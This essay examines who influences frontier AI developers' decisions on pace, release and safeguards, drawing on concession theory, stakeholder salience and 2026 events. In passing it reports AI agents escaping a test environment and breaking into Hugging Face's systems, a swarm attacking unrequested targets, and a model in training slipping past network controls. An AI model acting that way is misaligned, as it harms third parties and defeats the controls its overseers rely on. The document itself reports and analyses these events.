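# Who influences AI developers' strategy: executives, boards, policy staff and the public

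## Who decides how fast AI is developed, and who tries to influence them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their decisions largely determine the pace of AI (how fast capabilities increase and reach users) and its direction (what the companies build, for whom and under what limits). All five are American, so most of what is known about influencing AI developers comes from US companies, law and politics.

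Many people outside AI companies want a say in how fast AI is developed, including legislators, investors, customers, campaigners, academics and people who live next to data centres. Not all of them want AI to slow down, and investors and rival companies mostly push for faster development. Their influence depends on which decision they are trying to change, because different people inside a company make different decisions.

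### Five decisions and who takes them

The most important decisions are whether to start or pause a training run, whether to release a model and with what safeguards, whether to accept a customer, and whether to back or oppose a law.

Decisions about releasing models are the best documented. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, is a published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, executives ("OpenAI Leadership") approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 edition, it said the group's options range from approving a release to requesting more tests or stronger protections, and that its guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions". Under an earlier version of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling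 Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

Decisions about training became more formal during 2026. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each step from research to internal use to public release. These determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that does not require the group's involvement. Teams much lower in the hierarchy handle emergency stops. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of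 cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Management decides which customers to sell to. Cihon, Schuett and Baum give two examples from facial recognition in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021). Microsoft vetted its buyers and turned down a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted the technology on body and vehicle cameras. Axon, which supplies police forces, consulted an outside ethics board, and management followed the board's advice not to sell the technology.

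Positions on legislation are the most opaque of the five. Safety frameworks cover models, not lobbying. Policy staff normally prepare a position and the chief executive makes the final decision, but outsiders see only the result.

### Elite and mass audiences

Here, an audience is a group whose approval, money, labour, votes or permission a developer needs, or whose opinion it takes into account. Elite audiences, such as executives, directors, large investors, officials and leading experts, are small and have direct access or formal power. Mass audiences, such as voters, consumers and residents, are large and have influence through their numbers.

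Cihon, Schuett and Baum instead divide actors into those inside the company (managers, workers and investors) and those outside it (partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments). Their division doesn't line up with the elite/mass distinction. A chief scientist and one of thousands of employees who sign a petition are both insiders, but only the chief scientist can get a meeting with the chief executive. Employees are hard to classify as elite or mass because they act through numbers, as voters do, but their scarce skills give each of them more leverage than a consumer has. Journalists and nonprofits mostly pass pressure from one audience to another.

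| Decision | Who normally takes it | Elite channels | Mass channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or pause a training run | Research and safety leaders, with executives above them | Directors, outside evaluators, suppliers of chips and cloud computing | Permits for data centres; otherwise few |
| Release a model | Executives, on a safety group's advice | Board committees, regulators, rivals' releases | Reactions of users |
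| Set safeguards | Safety staff propose, executives approve | Experts, insurers, state attorneys general | Public anger after an accident; pressure for new laws |
| Accept a customer | Management | Large investors, ethics boards, partner companies | Petitions, protests, boycotts |
| Back or oppose a law | Chief executive and policy staff | Officials, legislators, industry bodies | Elections, shifts in public opinion |

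The right-hand column has the fewest entries in its top rows. Cihon, Schuett and Baum expected this in 2021, because research and training have few direct ties to the public and get little press coverage unless somebody leaks, so public action tends to affect how companies deploy AI. That may be a little out of date. They also observe that coverage of a risk peaks just after an incident of that type. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and internal testing made the evening news.

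A table like this proves very little. Adding more rows and more channels (joining the company, suing it, selling it chips, refusing to insure it) would not show which of them work. The 2021 survey has the same limit, and it acknowledges that it is qualitative and that its cases are partly a convenience sample.

### Why influence is hard to prove

One example is the sale of facial recognition to the police, which Cihon, Schuett and Baum follow across several companies. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, campaigned against Amazon's sales to governments. Hundreds of Amazon employees also signed a letter demanding that the company stop selling to law enforcement, but management continued the sales. Shareholders proposed resolutions on the subject in 2019 and 2020. Amazon tried to prevent a vote and the US securities regulator overruled it, but the resolutions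 failed. The ACLU reported that its campaign had been unsuccessful.

In 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and protests spread across the United States, IBM announced that it would no longer sell facial recognition to police forces. Amazon soon did the same, and then Microsoft, whose president acknowledged the other two companies' steps in an interview.

The protesters, IBM or the ACLU could have prompted Amazon to act. The ACLU's research was already available when the protests began. According to a three-author paper, the campaign "may have laid the groundwork", but each company might also have acted without the others. An observer could have called the campaign a failure in 2019 and a triumph a year later, without learning anything new about the campaign itself.

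The people involved are unreliable sources on who influenced a decision. Companies like to credit themselves. When OpenAI tightened its safety rules in August 2026, it stressed that the measures were part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). But OpenAI's own post of the same day opens with the breach as one of two developments behind the change. Campaigners have an incentive to credit their own pressure, since victories bring in members and donations.

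Failed employee petitions are also remembered less than successful ones, which makes petitions look more effective than they are. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to classify drone video, and Google left the project. People who write about AI and protest routinely cite this case. In the same year, about 6,000 Amazon employees asked their company to stop using AI for oil extraction, without result, according to Cihon, Schuett and Baum.

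AI developers often face several pressures at once. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. This followed the July break-in, a public promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, amid the September calls to slow down, and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US president and several AI companies. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same day it signed the agreements. The lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted them, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports it first, because four such contracts must take a long time to negotiate. Still, OpenAI may have seen the suit coming. The company itself cited the Accord, but it would be hard to quantify how much each pressure contributed.

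### Three tests and a scale

None of this makes influence unknowable. It does mean that a claim of influence has to survive some questions before anyone should believe it.

1. Did the company depart from a stated plan? If it announced something that it was going to do anyway, nobody moved it.
2. Did the change follow the pressure more closely than it followed an accident, a cost or a rival's move?
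3. Did the change last, and did it cost the company something?

Rivals count as an influence on developers because developers say openly that they watch each other. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one.

OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026 was expensive and a departure from plan, but it fails the test of timing. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical"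 level of hacking ability in its framework. The dates support this account, since the first restrictions came immediately after the incident, though one would expect a company to leave its critics out of such an account.

Something similar happened on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network controls. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The two stops came within a few months of each other, but neither is good evidence that an outsider can cause one.

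The tests tend to miss real influence. Developers keep many plans secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell when a developer has departed from one. Slow influence, which the ACLU may have had, is likely to fail the test of timing. Sometimes years of argument take effect only after an accident. A case that fails the tests is therefore unproven, but the pressure may still have had an effect.

How deep a change goes is separate from who caused it. A concession is a change that a company makes because of outside pressure. It can consist of words (a new statement), procedure (a new internal rule or outside check) or conduct (a costly change in what the company trains, sells or releases).

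OpenAI's arrangements for outside assessors show how a company's procedures can fall short of its promises. In September, Altman promised embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI put procedures in place through agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and called the four assessors well chosen, but concluded that the agreements do not meet the promise because they give less access than an employee has. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The agreements would be shown to affect OpenAI's conduct if it changed a run or held back a release because of something the assessors found.

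Laws can also produce procedure, and there the cause looks easier to establish. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is less clear whether the document changed anything, because OpenAI described it as applying relevant parts of a framework that it already had. The laws are also partly based on the companies' own rules, so a developer that complies with one may be following a version of its own rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework, 11 other companies followed, and those documents became a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules.

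Companies can also undo their own procedures more easily than it seems. GovAI notes that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, and it released a third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

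### Asking, warning and publishing

Influence requires less than control. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to use that capacity. Hardly anyone outside a frontier developer has control in this sense. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

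Their main comparison is with bank supervision. A bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding pay. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance, and can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator working inside an AI developer has none of this. The terms Apollo Research has described, as Mowshowitz quotes them, are consistent with this, since they cover only what Apollo can see and publish. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

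The argument is conceptual and draws on analogies from other fields, not on a survey of what laboratories do. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. But the central observation seems right, and it also applies inside the companies, because OpenAI's executives can reject advice from their Safety Advisory Group.

It is less clear whether asking, warning and publishing can change a developer's decisions when there is no power to enforce them. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that bank supervisors use their milder measures a thousand times for every use of the strongest one, and that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary. That number measures influence. But they add that a warning has little force if the recipient knows that no order will ever follow. Axon's management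 took its ethics board's advice, while Google dissolved its external AI advisory council soon after launching it, amid an outcry over its membership.

Unlike others who try to influence AI developers from outside, governments can compel them to act. California is trying to do so by suing OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from those he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is suing under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Legislators wrote neither law with AI training in mind. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

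## When a company gives way to outside pressure

People who cannot order a company to change can still hurt its business if it refuses. Economists use the term "private politics" for campaigns that put pressure on a company directly, through boycotts, protests or public criticism, without a change in the law. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) traces the concept to papers that David Baron, an economist at Stanford, published in 2001 and 2003. Many campaigners had turned to companies because they found legislatures slow and easy for industry to lobby.

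### The concession rule

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, treat a campaign as an offer that a company can take or leave. The campaigner demands a change, promises a reward if the company makes it (public praise, say, or a seal of approval) and threatens harm if it doesn't. The company gives way if

profit after the change + reward ≥ present profit − harm

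Threats don't always come off. In a footnote, the two economists therefore multiply the reward and the harm by the probability that the campaigner can raise the money to deliver them. Campaigners usually have little to offer as a reward, and leaving it out gives the simplest version of the rule. A company concedes if

C < p × H

- C is the cost of the change, meaning the profit the company would lose by making it. This includes business lost to rivals that don't make the change.
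- p is the probability that the campaign succeeds, in the sense that it actually delivers the harm.
- H is the harm, meaning the profit the company would lose if the campaign succeeded. Customers might leave, graduates might refuse to work there, or politicians might take an interest.

All three are the company's own estimates, so a campaign that executives wrongly think is dangerous works as well as one that is.

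### A safety report and a six-month delay

Suppose that a group runs the same campaign against an AI developer twice, with a different demand each time. The developer and its numbers are invented, but its revenue of about $34 billion over six months is realistic. Anthropic's prospectus gave revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Its revenue for the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), and the imaginary developer brings in revenue at that quarterly rate.

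If the campaign succeeds, it will cost the developer 3% of six months' revenue, or about $1 billion. Executives put its chance of success at 20%, so the expected cost is $200 million.

The group first demands that the developer publish a safety report on each new model. The extra testing, writing and legal review would cost $20 million, and the developer agrees. The group then demands that the developer delay its next model by six months. The developer refuses because it expects to lose a fifth of its revenue, or $6.8 billion, as customers move to rivals' newer models.

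Better campaigning would hardly help, because even a campaign certain to succeed would threaten only $1 billion. With a 20% chance of success, the group would have to threaten more than $34 billion of harm, which is everything the developer earns in those six months.

If every rival also delays for six months and the other assumptions stay the same, customers have nothing newer to move to. The developer then loses only 0.5% of its revenue, or $170 million, so it agrees to the delay.

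| Demand (invented figures) | Cost of conceding | Probability × harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety report | $20 million | $200 million | Concedes |
| Six-month delay, alone | $6.8 billion | $200 million | Refuses |
| Six-month delay, rivals delay too | $170 million | $200 million | Concedes |

The example treats lost revenue as lost profit, which is roughly fair for a company like Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. The loss of a fifth is a guess. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. A delay would cost much less than 80%, because many customers would keep using the older model, but a fifth doesn't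 seem too high.

The 0.5% is the generous assumption. Coordination has to remove about 97% of the cost of the delay before this campaign can win. One large rival outside the agreement could spoil it, and so could the makers of open models, which anyone can download. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. If only the developers of closed models stopped for six months, open models might catch up.

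### Why pace needs coordination

Campaigners can win safety reports from one company at a time, but probably not a long delay. Anthropic's position is consistent with this. It told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as accepting embedded evaluators unilaterally but treating any slowdown as something the whole industry must do together or not at all. A company that would prefer not to slow down also has a reason to set that condition.

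A company that has conceded wants its rivals to concede too. Baron and Diermeier's main example is the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group that campaigned against banks for financing destructive projects in developing countries. RAN planned to target JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America after Citigroup. Once Citigroup had given in, its chief executive, Charles Prince, volunteered to phone both banks and press them to follow, and RAN accepted.

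This suggests that people who want AI to slow down could make a demand that is easier for a developer to meet. They could ask it to promise a pause if named rivals pause too, or to support a law that binds all of them. Either promise requires little of the developer until the others join, so it is weak evidence that the developer would go through with it.

Companies also coordinate to protect themselves. When campaigners can choose among several targets, each company has a reason to improve slightly more than the others to avoid being targeted. The American forest products industry set up a common forestry standard, and more than 90% of its members took part. Baron and Diermeier explain this as a way to avoid such competition, so an industry agreement can limit concessions as well as spread them.

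### How the rule fits past campaigns

RAN wanted to end logging in old-growth forests. Few consumers could name the timber companies, so it went first to their customers, beginning with the copy-shop chain Kinko's and the home improvement retailer Home Depot. Lowe's, another retailer, agreed before RAN had run any advertisements. The timber company Boise Cascade then faced losing part of its market and agreed to stop logging in these forests. In terms of the rule, RAN raised H for a company that the public could not hurt directly. Anthropic is in some ways a similar target, since it had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each in September 2026, according to The Business Times.

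Animal rights campaigns against product testing succeeded with cosmetics companies and failed with pharmaceutical ones, according to a history of boycotts that Baron and Diermeier cite. They attribute the difference to how easily the public can take part. But a drug company would also find animal testing much harder to give up, so the difference could come from either the strength of the pressure or the difficulty of giving in to it.

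The simple rule explains the banks less well. Citigroup resisted RAN for three years before it conceded, JP Morgan Chase resisted for one, and Bank of America conceded immediately. If conceding was the better choice for Citigroup in the end, the rule doesn't explain why it didn't concede at the start. In a fuller version of the model, a company can spend money on fighting the campaign, which lowers p, and can wait to see how much support the campaign attracts. The other two banks would also have learned something about their own chances from Citigroup's defeat.

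That is plausible, but Baron and Diermeier use these cases to illustrate their theory, not to test it. Measured effects of boycotts on sales and share prices are better evidence. Outsiders rarely see C, p or H, so they can nearly always find values that fit whatever happened. For example, they can't use the rule to determine why Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police, because protests raise H, a rival's exit lowers C, and either could explain the decision. The rule is more useful for comparing different demands on the same company, as in the example above, than for explaining a single decision.

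### Whose pressure managers notice

Managers have limited time and ignore most threats, although the rule assumes they weigh every one. In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a theory of "stakeholder salience" to explain which groups get managers' attention. It holds that managers attend most to groups they believe have power (the means to impose their will), legitimacy (a claim that seems proper) and urgency (a claim that cannot wait), and can easily ignore a group with only one of these.

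Directors have power and legitimacy because of their position. They usually lack urgency, so the theory predicts that they matter most after an accident or when a decision needs their vote. Formal power also varies between companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

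Staff have legitimacy as insiders, and their power depends on how hard they are to replace. Anthropic's employees receive a special class of shares that carries votes on only a few matters, so most of their power is informal. The theory predicts that ten senior researchers who threaten to leave before a training run will get more attention than a thousand colleagues who sign a letter and stay.

The public has a legitimate claim on an AI developer but very little direct power over it, and public concern becomes urgent only for short periods. Developers are therefore likely to pay much more attention to the public after an incident, then lose interest within months unless officials, voters or large customers turn the concern into a threat. Anthropic evidently takes that possibility seriously, since it warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash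 and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

A group can get executives' attention without winning a concession. Executives may listen carefully to a director and still find a six-month delay too expensive. The theory also shares the concession rule's weakness, because it is easy to decide that a group was powerful once it has won. A fair test would rate the groups in advance and then check whose demands companies met.

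### Looking better or being better

Campaigns mostly threaten a company's reputation, so they reward what the public can see. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston warned that campaigns can push companies to look better instead of actually improving. Johnston, who had campaigned for cage-free eggs, compared this to specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted.

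Johnston's example was an advertising campaign that attacked developers' safety frameworks and quoted AI leaders' own admissions that the technology could go catastrophically wrong. He thought that both the frankness and the frameworks deserved encouragement, even though the frameworks might be inadequate. If campaigners use them to attack companies, executives may talk less about danger and companies may publish fewer policies, while developers that never said or published anything escape criticism. He preferred the approach of animal charities that publicly praise a restaurant chain for a partial reform, which shows its competitors that making progress reduces the pressure.

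One reply was that people who believe their product might cause a catastrophe, and build it anyway, have earned the public's outrage. Another commenter doubted that executives would ever go quiet, because they would lose control of the debate, and argued that belligerent groups make moderate ones more acceptable. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* offers some support for the second claim, describing how pressure from RAN made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for the retailer Staples. Johnston answered the commenter that extreme demands about an issue may well help moderate reforms, but that attacks on a moderate reform do not help it. The commenter withdrew the objection.

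Baron and Diermeier's mathematical model includes a version of Johnston's worry. In their worked example, if a campaigner can credibly promise to leave alone any company that improves enough voluntarily, a change less than half the size of the full demand is enough to prevent a campaign. If the campaigner can't make that promise, the company makes no voluntary change, because it would only become the starting point for the next demand. A promise from one group also doesn't bind the others. Groups that campaign on AI disagree about whether safety frameworks are progress at all, so a developer has little reason to expect that publishing one will spare it from further pressure.

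If outsiders praised safety reports unconditionally, a developer could earn that praise with words and procedure, without changing its conduct. A demand is harder to satisfy with appearances if it specifies which tests the company must run, on which models, and who will check the results.

### When conceding is expensive

Pressure campaigns may work only where conceding costs a company little. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs knows how much more it will pay for one ingredient, but an AI developer that falls behind may be unable to put an upper limit on its loss. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Executives who believe that will expect a six-month delay to cost them more than six months of sales.

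This objection looks largely right about consumer campaigns. RAN expected to spend about $1 million a year on a campaign. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Financial Express, so it could absorb a large loss of revenue.

But a race between AI developers also increases the harm that some people can do to them. If a lead of a few weeks is worth billions, a delay of a few weeks is a serious threat, whether it results from the departure of a research team, a supplier's refusal or the loss of a permit. People who can cause such delays therefore have leverage over the pace of development that most consumers lack.

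### Beliefs and precedents

The rule also omits what a company's leaders believe. RAN targeted Ford rather than General Motors, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more. One reason was that Ford's chief executive, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes, and a campaign might give him an opportunity to go further. A chief executive who privately wants to slow down might likewise welcome pressure because it would help persuade investors. One who thinks the world is safer with his own company in the lead might refuse even a delay that would not hurt the company. Baron and Diermeier allow for companies that refuse all coercion on principle, but their basic model represents this only as a fixed probability.

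A company can refuse even a cheap demand because it fears setting a precedent. Suppose the imaginary developer expects that publishing its $20 million safety report will bring 11 more demands of the same size. The total cost would be $240 million, more than the expected harm of $200 million, so the developer refuses to publish. This may be one reason companies like to present a concession as something they had planned anyway.

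Campaigners also demand more from companies they expect to yield. In Baron and Diermeier's model, this gives an accommodating company a reason to appear stubborn, for example by challenging regulators in court or fighting shareholder resolutions. Pressure on AI developers could therefore make some of them oppose regulation harder than they otherwise would.

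## Chief executives and founders

The same threat can succeed with one chief executive and fail with another because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or what a delay would achieve. Only a few people's opinions matter in this way at a frontier developer. Senior executives approve releases and can stop the largest training runs, and many of them founded their companies. Some founders also control enough votes to be hard to remove.

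### How much difference a leader makes

In 1984 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed upper-echelons theory, which holds that executives face more information than they can take in, so their experience and values affect what they notice and how they interpret it. Two companies in the same position may choose different strategies because different people lead them. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein added in 1987 that executives' effect on strategy depends on their discretion, or freedom to act. The head of a young company in a fast-growing industry has far more discretion than the head of a regulated electricity company.

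Later tests gave mixed results. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who moved between large American companies and found that some of their habits, such as those on acquisitions and borrowing, moved with them. But boards may hire people who suit the strategy they already want. To test this, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, in *Managers with and without Style* (2013), studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company strategy, such as death or illness. They found that company policies changed no more than usual afterwards.

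*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) used political donations to measure how liberal or conservative 249 chief executives were. Companies with more liberal chief executives did more on social responsibility, especially where the chief executive was powerful. This is a correlation, and boards could be choosing chief executives whose values already match the company's.

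Nobody has run such a test on AI developers, and there are too few of them for statistics to help much. The sceptical explanation fits founders less well, since no board hired Dario Amodei to carry out a strategy that Anthropic already had. A leader's beliefs therefore probably matter more at frontier developers than at most large companies. Competition reduces this influence, because a company whose leader slows down alone may fall behind.

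### Nine hours in September

In July 2026, after employees of several developers signed a letter about slowing down, Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each has a reason not to. The obvious way out is for one leader to make a move that the others can see and match.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6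 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

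When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of work on the models then available could greatly reduce the risk, though he was not asking anyone to stop training.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three AI leaders responded to the essay the same day. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman agreed 90 minutes later. That evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

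Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise, that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk soon qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would not change the pace of training inside the companies.

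Altman probably believed there was a problem before the essay. He said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The day before the essay, he had told Fortune in an interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei's move made it less risky for Altman to acknowledge the problem publicly and gave him a specific promise to match.

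Rivals can also influence each other through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates, though this is an executive's account of his own success. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. Even so, a sought-after researcher with two job offers can probably get a message to a chief executive that would not get through in a petition.

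### The executives who disagreed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He apparently thinks each company can decide for itself when to delay a model.

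Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Hock Tan of Broadcom, whose companies sell chips to AI developers, were also unconvinced, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Both had an obvious interest in continued growth, but Amodei had interests too, since his company was about to go public. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" that might serve both safety and commercial strategy.

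Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, made the more careful objection that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". He supported independent evaluation but opposed limits negotiated by the leading laboratories. Amodei's own essay gives Dorsey's objection some support, because it lists among the benefits of coordinated pacing that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that agree to slow down together would keep their ranking, and whoever writes the limits can favor the current leaders.

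Amodei's later proposals partly answer Dorsey. In November he asked for a law that would cover frontier developers but not smaller companies, with a qualified public agency setting the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The leading companies would still have more influence over the agency than anyone else, since they know the most about the models it would regulate.

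### Accidents as the rival explanation

Several accidents happened in the same months as the appeals, so the executives might have acted as they did without any persuasion.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic asks developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown | Appeal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Accident |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause parts of their training | Restraint |
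| 12 September | Amodei's essay and the replies | Appeal |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model in training gets past network controls; an 11-day stop follows | Accident, restraint |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Agreement |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus discloses a delay to its next large training run | Restraint |

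OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the break-in. The company's August and September stops both followed accidents. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The essay may have made these decisions easier to defend, but the accidents and test results are enough to explain them.

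Anthropic's summer pause looks similar. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had its own incidents, which he describes as less severe than OpenAI's.

Accidents are a weaker explanation for the appeals, some of which came before the break-in. A month before it, Anthropic wanted developers, including itself, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In the same month, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. But the June offer applied only if every rival did the same, as a sceptical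 programmer's blog, Tech Trenches, notes in *Same Song, New Ticker*. By September Amodei was willing to take one step alone, and the break-in is a plausible reason for that change.

The accident didn't affect everyone the same way. Huang, Zuckerberg and President Trump could all read about the break-in, but none of them concluded that the industry should slow down. Upper-echelons theory predicts such differences, since people with different beliefs and interests interpret the same event differently.

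Independent researchers also influenced how executives interpreted the accident. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. Amodei linked to that investigation when he described the swarm as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". A scientist who can explain an accident within weeks may therefore influence a chief executive more than one who predicted it years earlier.

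Political pressure is another possible cause. Berkowitz points out that the midterm elections were 51 days away, that members of Congress wanted to act against AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Public restraint might have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. That could explain the timing of the endorsements, but not why Anthropic had taken a similar position in June.

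### Dealing directly with the president

Executives can copy a rival's promise quickly, but agreeing with rivals on limits is harder. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The need for government support gives a US president something close to a veto over the second step of the plan.

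Trump rejected a slowdown within days. He called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax" and said that critics of AI development and data centres were serving a "Bad and Evil Cause". On Monday 14 September, he spoke to Huang by phone while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and argued that a slowdown would help his political opponents and China. "We're not going to let that happen, sir," Huang replied, to applause. Altman instead responded indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

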